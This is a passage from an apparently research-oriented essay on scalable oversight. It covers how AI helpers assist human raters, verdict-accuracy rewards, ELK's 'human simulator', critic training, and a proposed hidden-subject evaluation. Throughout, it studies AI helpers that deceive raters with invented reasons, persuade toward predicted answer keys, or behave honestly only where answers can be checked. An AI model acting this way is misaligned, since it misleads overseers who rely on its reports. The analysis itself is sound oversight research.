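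Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, distinguish harm from loss of autonomy. They define rational persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's reason, and say that manipulation typically bypasses reason. Manipulation can therefore wrong people even when it benefits them. In one of their examples, lines painted progressively closer together on German motorways make drivers safer by creating the illusion that they are speeding up, which causes them to slow down.

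Giving someone a false reason is harder to classify, because the person still reasons about it. Gabriel and colleagues doubt this counts as rational persuasion, since the person is weighing something that only looks like a reason. On that view, a rater who rejects the path check because of an invented crash has been wronged, even though the verdict is correct.

The rater's autonomy matters in practice when the rater's job is to oversee an AI system. Other people rely on the verdict because they believe someone examined the answer. If the helper steered the rater to its own conclusion, the verdict only repeats that conclusion, and the people relying on it wrongly think they have a second opinion. The rater's consent wouldn't fix this, because the people who use the verdict would still be misled.

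The strongest objection to steering is that a technique that works without evidence can promote a false conclusion as easily as a true one. This objection doesn't depend on either moral view. Li and Yin used the same model of human behaviour and the same search for both purposes, and changed only the target decision. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised quiz takers' accuracy more than paid human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones.

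These experiments show that one system or method can do both, but none of them trained a helper to produce true verdicts and then tested whether it had also become better at producing false ones, which is the test a developer would need. Sound evidence should help much more with true conclusions than with false ones, so comparing the helper's improvement on each would indicate how much of its success came from steering.

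### What the remedies catch and miss

The table applies three possible tests to messages that lead a rater to reject the faulty path check. The last test is whether the rater could name another path that gets through, such as one into "/safedir_backup".

| Message | Are its claims true? | Could it withstand a confident message that the code is safe? | Could the rater name another such path? |
|---|---|---|---|
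| Shows that a path into "/safedir_old" passes | Yes | Yes, because the rater can try it | Probably |
| Says only that the code is certainly unsafe | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Invents a crash on long file names | No | Only if nobody tries it | No |
| Says that the code lacks comments and tests | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Checking every claim for truth would catch the invented crash, and also the explanations of Li and Yin if the checker could compare the scores with the AI model's actual behaviour. It can't show that a stated confidence of 90% is too high without looking at many answers. It also needs more ground truth than the reward does, since the developer must know whether each claim is true as well as which verdict is correct.

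True claims can mislead too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real plane crashes to keep them from boarding a flight. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested how much it helps to restrict a model to true claims. The model argued for or against conspiracy theories, and in one experiment it had instructions to use only accurate information. When it agreed to argue for a conspiracy under this restriction, it was 64% as effective as the unrestricted standard model. It emphasized suggestive facts and left out context. Its arguments against conspiracies were about as effective with the restriction as without it. The restriction therefore gave true conclusions an advantage but did not prevent the model from steering people toward false ones.

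Another remedy is to reward the helper for verdicts that remain correct when raters also receive wrong or opposing help. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, stating a conclusion helped raters when the helper was right but hurt them when it was wrong. Adding wrong messages to training would therefore shift the reward toward showing evidence.

The difficulty is producing messages that argue for false conclusions. If the helper writes them and is rewarded when the rater resists them, it will learn to make them weak. A separate opponent rewarded for misleading the rater avoids this problem, but the developer then has a model trained to deceive, as in the prover-verifier games. Showing both sides together also requires the rater to examine where they conflict, and in the same fact-checking experiments, opposing arguments made little difference. An invented fact can still mislead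 the rater if the opponent cannot disprove it.

A developer could also ask raters for their reasons and withhold the reward when those reasons are wrong. This catches a helper that only asserts its conclusion, because the rater has no reason to report. It catches an invented reason only if someone checks it. But raters can repeat a sound reason without understanding it. Carroll and colleagues also warn that people can be mistaken about how a system affects them, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

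Asking raters to apply the reason tests their understanding better than asking them to state it. A rater who understood why "/safedir_old" passes can produce another path that passes, while one who copied the helper's explanation may not. The developer must vary these questions, because a helper that can predict them will supply the answers in advance. The questions also take up raters' time, and someone has to write one for every answer being rated.

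Telling raters how the developer trained the helper makes its influence less hidden, but doesn't show them which messages to doubt. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI system was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice questions. The share who recognized overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%, and people followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected right advice more often, so their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without this support. With calibrated advice and the same support, the gain was 12.5 points.

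Participants lost trust in the predictions, which were as accurate as before, instead of only subtracting the excess confidence. The warning may have contributed, because its example was a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The experiment also combined the warning with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. A notice that the helper's training rewarded correct verdicts might instead make raters trust it too much.

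When the only problem is that raters under-react to probabilities, the developer can correct their reports and keep the helper's message honest. Suppose a rater moves only halfway from 50% to the stated probability, so they report 60% after hearing "70%". The developer doubles the report's distance from 50%, records 70%, and scores the helper on that figure. The corrected figure always equals the helper's claim, so under a proper scoring rule the helper again gets its best expected score by being honest. The developer has to measure how each rater responds to stated probabilities, and the correction doesn't cover persuasive wording or selective facts. It suits raters whose reports go into a dataset, but a doctor who acts on their own uncorrected belief would still under-react.

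## From tasks with known answers to tasks without them

A developer who trains a helper on mathematics and code hopes it will also help people judge work that has no answer key, such as a research proposal or a long policy report. The developer cannot reward the helper on those tasks, so its behaviour there results from its training on other tasks.

### What changes after training

At least five things can differ between the training tasks and the tasks where people need help.

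| Change | Example | What may stop working | Could answers held back from training test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | School mathematics to research mathematics | The helper reaches wrong conclusions more often | Yes, while experts can still mark them |
| New subjects | Code to medicine | The helper looks for the wrong faults, or is too sure of itself | Yes |
| Real errors | Planted bugs to a model's own bugs | The helper misses faults unlike the planted ones | Yes, once someone has found the errors |
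| Human raters | A simulated reader to a doctor | Wording that worked on a model fails with people | Yes |
| No agreed answer | Whether a program works to whether a policy is fair | No verdict counts as correct | No |

Losses from several changes can compound. Suppose a helper provides 20 points of uplift in training, and each of the first four changes removes 30% of what is left. The uplift in use is then 20 × 0.7⁴, or about 5 points. An experiment that makes only one of these changes would still show an uplift of 14 points.

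### Two helpers with the same score

One helper might work out what is relevant to whether an answer is true and show it to the rater. Another might predict which verdict the answer key contains, then write whatever this rater will find convincing in favour of that verdict. In the invented example below, both helpers reach the same conclusions, but raters follow the second more readily.

| | Rater correct when the helper is right | Rater correct when the helper is wrong | Average if the helper is right 90% of the time | Average if the helper is right 60% of the time |
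|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 70% | 50% | 68% | 62% |
| With the helper that shows evidence | 90% | 50% | 86% | 74% |
| With the helper that persuades | 95% | 5% | 86% | 59% |

If both are right on 90% of the training tasks, they earn the same reward. On harder tasks, where both are right 60% of the time, the first raises the rater's accuracy by 12 points and the second lowers it by 3.

This comparison is generous to the persuading helper because it assumes that this helper's conclusions stay as good as the other helper's. When there is no answer key, a helper that has learned to predict answer keys might instead argue for the verdict a typical expert would give, or for the one the rater already favours.

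A developer could catch the persuading helper in this example by looking separately at the labelled answers the helper gets wrong, where raters are right only 5% of the time. But a helper could show evidence on every kind of task in the training set and persuade only on other kinds, which no measurement on the training tasks would reveal.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes a similar problem, using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a false picture. People watching the predicted video cannot tell whether the diamond is safe, but the model must somehow represent the tampering in order to predict the false picture.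 The researchers want to train an extra part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

An obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people can see everything that happens, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the model represents into terms that people use, and answers from that.
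- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, what people believe is true, so both reporters give the same answers. The training score depends only on those answers, so both reporters get the same score. When the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

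Training could therefore produce either reporter, depending on something other than the score, such as which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the reporter would also answer honestly beyond the simple cases, since the model must already represent what is happening in order to predict the video. They argue only that a perfect score on the simple cases does not guarantee this.

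The comparison with helpers is imperfect because people write the labels in the vault example. When those people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator. A verdict-accuracy reward uses labels obtained independently of the rater, so a helper that only repeats what the rater already believes provides no uplift. This rules out the simplest human simulator, but not a helper that simulates the people who wrote the answer key and also predicts what will convince the rater.

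### Conditions that favour showing evidence

If a label records the result of running a program, the helper has to predict how the program behaves, but if it records an expert's opinion, the best prediction includes the expert's mistakes. Training on labels from several sources, such as program runs, later events and experts from different fields, should therefore make it harder for the helper to do well by imitating any one of them. This gives the helper a reason to reach true conclusions, but not necessarily to show what supports them.

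Which behaviour is simpler to learn also matters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which review entries to a contest on the vault problem, discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. The human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit what a person sees. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, adding this random choice would still be simpler and faster. A reward for specific critiques would have a similar weakness, because a persuading helper could pick any plausible fault and describe it in detail.

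Using a wide range of raters could make persuasion harder to learn, since a message tailored to one person's weaknesses may fail with another. A test case that anyone can run should convince most raters. But a confident tone may also convince most of them, so variety among raters is only a partial remedy.

Another approach is to make someone use the information. *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes making the predicting model forecast the video from the reporter's answers. The human simulator's answers leave out what a person would not notice, so the forecasts get worse, provided that some training cases require more understanding than people have. To apply this to a helper, a developer could show its critique to a second reader and ask for predictions about tests that the critique does not mention, much as raters of the path check could try to name another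 path that gets through. But if the second reader is a model, the helper might learn to pass on the information in a form that people can't follow.

### Calibration on unfamiliar subjects

Band and colleagues trained their helper only on trivia questions, then tested it without further training on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, science exam questions, biomedical questions written by experts, and short biographies of 500 people. For the biographies, Claude 2 split the text into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy with the trained helper and the calibration error for three versions of the model.

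| Test | Accuracy, trained helper | Error, model trained for factual accuracy | Error, starting model | Error, trained helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 64.7% | 36.7 points | 16.6 points | 10.8 points |
| *Jeopardy!* | 65.7% | 35.9 points | 16.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Science exams | 56.9% | 43.9 points | 31.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Biomedical questions | 38.9% | 62.0 points | 38.9 points | 34.2 points |
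| Claims in biographies | 46.8% | 60.1 points | 30.1 points | 26.6 points |

The benefit of the reward carried over in every case. The trained helper's error was 3.5 to 10 points lower than that of the starting model, which already stated its confidence. This is good evidence that the training taught something more general than how to answer trivia questions.

But the helper did not become much more cautious when the questions became harder. Accuracy fell from 65% on trivia to 39% on biomedical questions. If the helper's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, the reader's average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, so it fell only from about 76% to 73%. A reader who had learned to trust the helper's figures on trivia would be badly misled on the biomedical questions.

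Part of the problem is the underlying model rather than how the helper writes. Band and colleagues also tested summaries that stated how often each claim appeared in eight paragraphs from that model. These summaries had a calibration error of 11.2 points on trivia and 37.4 on biomedical questions. The model evidently repeats many of its biomedical mistakes across paragraphs, so they look like things it knows. GPT-4 was right much more often on the biomedical questions (62%), but its calibration error was still 35.6 points when the researchers asked it to state its uncertainty.

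The biography results also show how accuracy can improve without better knowledge. Both versions that stated their confidence made more accurate claims than the model trained for factual accuracy, but Band and colleagues attribute this to those versions' tendency to make less precise claims. None of these tests on new material involved human readers, so they don't show whether the results carry over from simulated readers to people.

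### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studied the move from easy to hard tasks using mathematics problems at five difficulty levels. The researchers trained a model to evaluate solutions, using human supervision only for the three easiest levels. They then used this evaluator to choose among solutions to harder problems, or to provide the reward for training another model. Training with this reward could outperform both imitating worked solutions and rewarding correct final answers, even when those two methods used problems and answers from all five levels.

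This result is encouraging for the idea that skill in judging carries over to harder questions. But the evaluator judged answers automatically rather than helping people judge them, so the result also supports the main alternative to a verdict-accuracy reward, training a judge directly on the labels. The harder problems were also in the same subject as the easier ones and had known answers.

How well training carries over on one kind of task can be a poor guide to how well it carries over on another. In his 2024 talk, Leike described OpenAI experiments in which a small model labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger model clearly outperformed the small one on a range of standard language tasks, but it did hardly any better at predicting which of two responses people would prefer. Leike pointed out that anyone who had seen only the results on the standard tasks would have expected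 a much larger improvement on preference prediction.

Once a developer uses verdicts to train another system, that system's answers also change, adapting to whatever the judge misses. Ye and Benton measured this with short stories and research plans. They trained a small model on grades from a copy of itself and used a stronger model's grades as the standard. The stronger model's grades rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. At its best, this training achieved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. To avoid the decline, they needed fresh feedback from the stronger model on the small model's new answers.

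The same could happen with assisted raters. A helper might work well on today's research proposals, but training a model to win the raters' approval would produce proposals with faults that both the helper and the raters overlook. The developer would then need new labels, which are unavailable for these tasks.

### Critics for writing and research reports

Some developers train critics directly on tasks that have no answer key. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained a critic for creative writing and research reports in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026). The critic comments on a draft, and another model, the *actor*, revises it. A judge, the larger model gpt-oss-120B, then reads the task, draft, critique and revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that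 part of the text improved.

The researchers compared this reward with two simpler ones by having the same actor revise the same drafts. The drafts averaged 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the actor | Gain in score after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120B, without special training | 1.49 |
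| Critic rewarded for how good its critique looks | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded when the revision is better | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for the judge's combined score | 2.78 |

Of the three trained critics, the one rewarded for writing good-looking critiques did worst, and it is the closest to a helper trained on approval. Larger models wrote better-looking critiques, but these did not reliably lead to better revisions. Both findings support rewarding a critique for its effect on whoever uses it.

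The scores all came from a model's opinion of the writing, so they don't show that the critiques are correct. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, chose the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of the prompts tested, but two models can have the same preferences or make the same mistakes. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts and preferred the text from the model trained with the new critic 42 times and the text from the original model 3 times. This comparison also measures approval, and no one used the critiques to judge whether a text was sound.

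The experiment gives some evidence of what happens when a critic trained for one reader is used with another. Kim and colleagues trained separate critics for three actors, then used each critic to train the same actor, Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised its score to 75.96. Critics trained for the smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it to 75.08 and 74.62, both below the 75.41 it reached with the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic. Training a critic for a different reader was therefore less useful than choosing a more capable critic. People probably differ from a simulated reader more than these models differ from one another.

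Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* whether a weak model's critiques can improve a stronger model when the weak model can't reliably judge the answers. With critiques from a much smaller model, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test.

It is unclear how much of this came from the critiques, because Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, merely asking for a revision produced about a third of the best critic's gain. Another comparison by Jin and colleagues also suggests that some of the gain did not depend on good critiques. They gave the model 16 attempts at each instruction and counted a success if any attempt was right. The success rate was 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with them. It was still 88.0% when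 the researchers reused one critique for all the attempts, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the science questions, however, the entire gain disappeared with critiques chosen this way.

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to answer as if it had received a useful critique. This method, *on-policy critique distillation*, uses the model's own current answers and keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Accuracy on 121 new science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method is meant for tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge, but it has not yet been tested without known answers here, because filtering the critiques and choosing the best moment to stop training both require an answer key.

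CriticGPT reviewed "flawless" answers, most of which were not about code. This came closer to testing carry-over with people, but the only ground truth was the reviewers' own judgment.

### A test with one subject's answers hidden

A direct test would use subjects that all have known answers, and treat one of them as if it had none.

1. The developer chooses several subjects, such as mathematics, code, fact-checking and medicine. Someone outside the training team keeps the medical labels.
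2. The team trains the helper on the other subjects and makes every decision, including when to stop training, without using the medical labels.
3. The team runs the helper on medical answers that contain models' own mistakes. The person with the labels records where the helper's conclusion is wrong.
4. People who know some medicine, but less than the experts who wrote the labels, judge the answers. Separate groups work alone, with the trained helper, with the same model before this training, and with explanations from an automatic judge trained on the same labels.
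5. The researchers compare the groups' accuracy, separately for cases where the helper is right and where it is wrong.
6. They repeat the test with a different subject hidden each time.

The cases where the helper is wrong are essential. If both helpers in the earlier example were right on 90% of the medical answers, we could not tell them apart by their averages.

Real differences in raters' accuracy when the helper is wrong will be smaller than in that example. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 390 verdicts per group. If the helper is wrong on 10% of answers, an ordinary sample would need 3,900 verdicts per group to include that many. The researchers could instead choose answers so that the helper is wrong on 30% of them, which reduces the total to 1,300 per group. They would then calculate overall uplift by weighting each kind of case by how often it normally occurs. As with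 deliberately wrong help, raters shouldn't learn the correct answers during the test.

The helper passes if it raises raters' accuracy overall and if, when it is wrong, raters do no worse than they would alone. To be worth its cost, it must also beat the automatic judge, both when the judge works alone and when it explains its conclusions to raters.

Even a clear pass would leave some doubt, because someone could still check the answers in the hidden subject. A helper might show evidence wherever an answer could be marked and rely on persuasion elsewhere. Researchers could reduce this doubt by including questions that nobody, including the person holding the labels, can answer during the test but that later events will settle, such as whether an experiment will replicate. They would have to wait for those answers.

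### Questions of value

Many judgments combine facts with values. Whether a research plan is worth funding depends on its likely benefits and risks, and on how much risk is acceptable. A helper that passes the hidden-subject test may help people judge the benefits and risks more accurately, but the test can't show that it helps them weigh one against the other.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate these parts mathematically. They model a person's evaluation as a sum over features of what happened, with each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person values it. The person can be wrong about the strengths. In one example, evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval shows that they value grasping, and a developer who knew what they believed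 could reward actual grasping instead.

But even when a person's beliefs are accurate, their scores may not reveal their values. Suppose someone scores research plans by benefit and risk, and every plan they see has equal amounts of both. If they give each plan two points per unit of benefit, the scores fit someone who values benefit at 2 and ignores risk, but also someone who values benefit at 3 and subtracts 1 per unit of risk. For a new plan with one unit of benefit and three of risk, the first person would give a score of 2 and the second would give 0. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the cases they see cover enough combinations of features. The proof assumes that the developer knows which features matter and how the person forms beliefs about them.

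People may also weigh the same facts differently, so one person's values can't determine the correct label for everyone. If the developer uses the majority's opinion as the label, a verdict-accuracy reward gives the helper credit for moving everyone else toward the majority. The developer could reward the helper only for improving raters' factual beliefs and leave the weighing to them. But the helper can still influence the decision by choosing which facts to present, and deciding which facts deserve attention depends partly on values.
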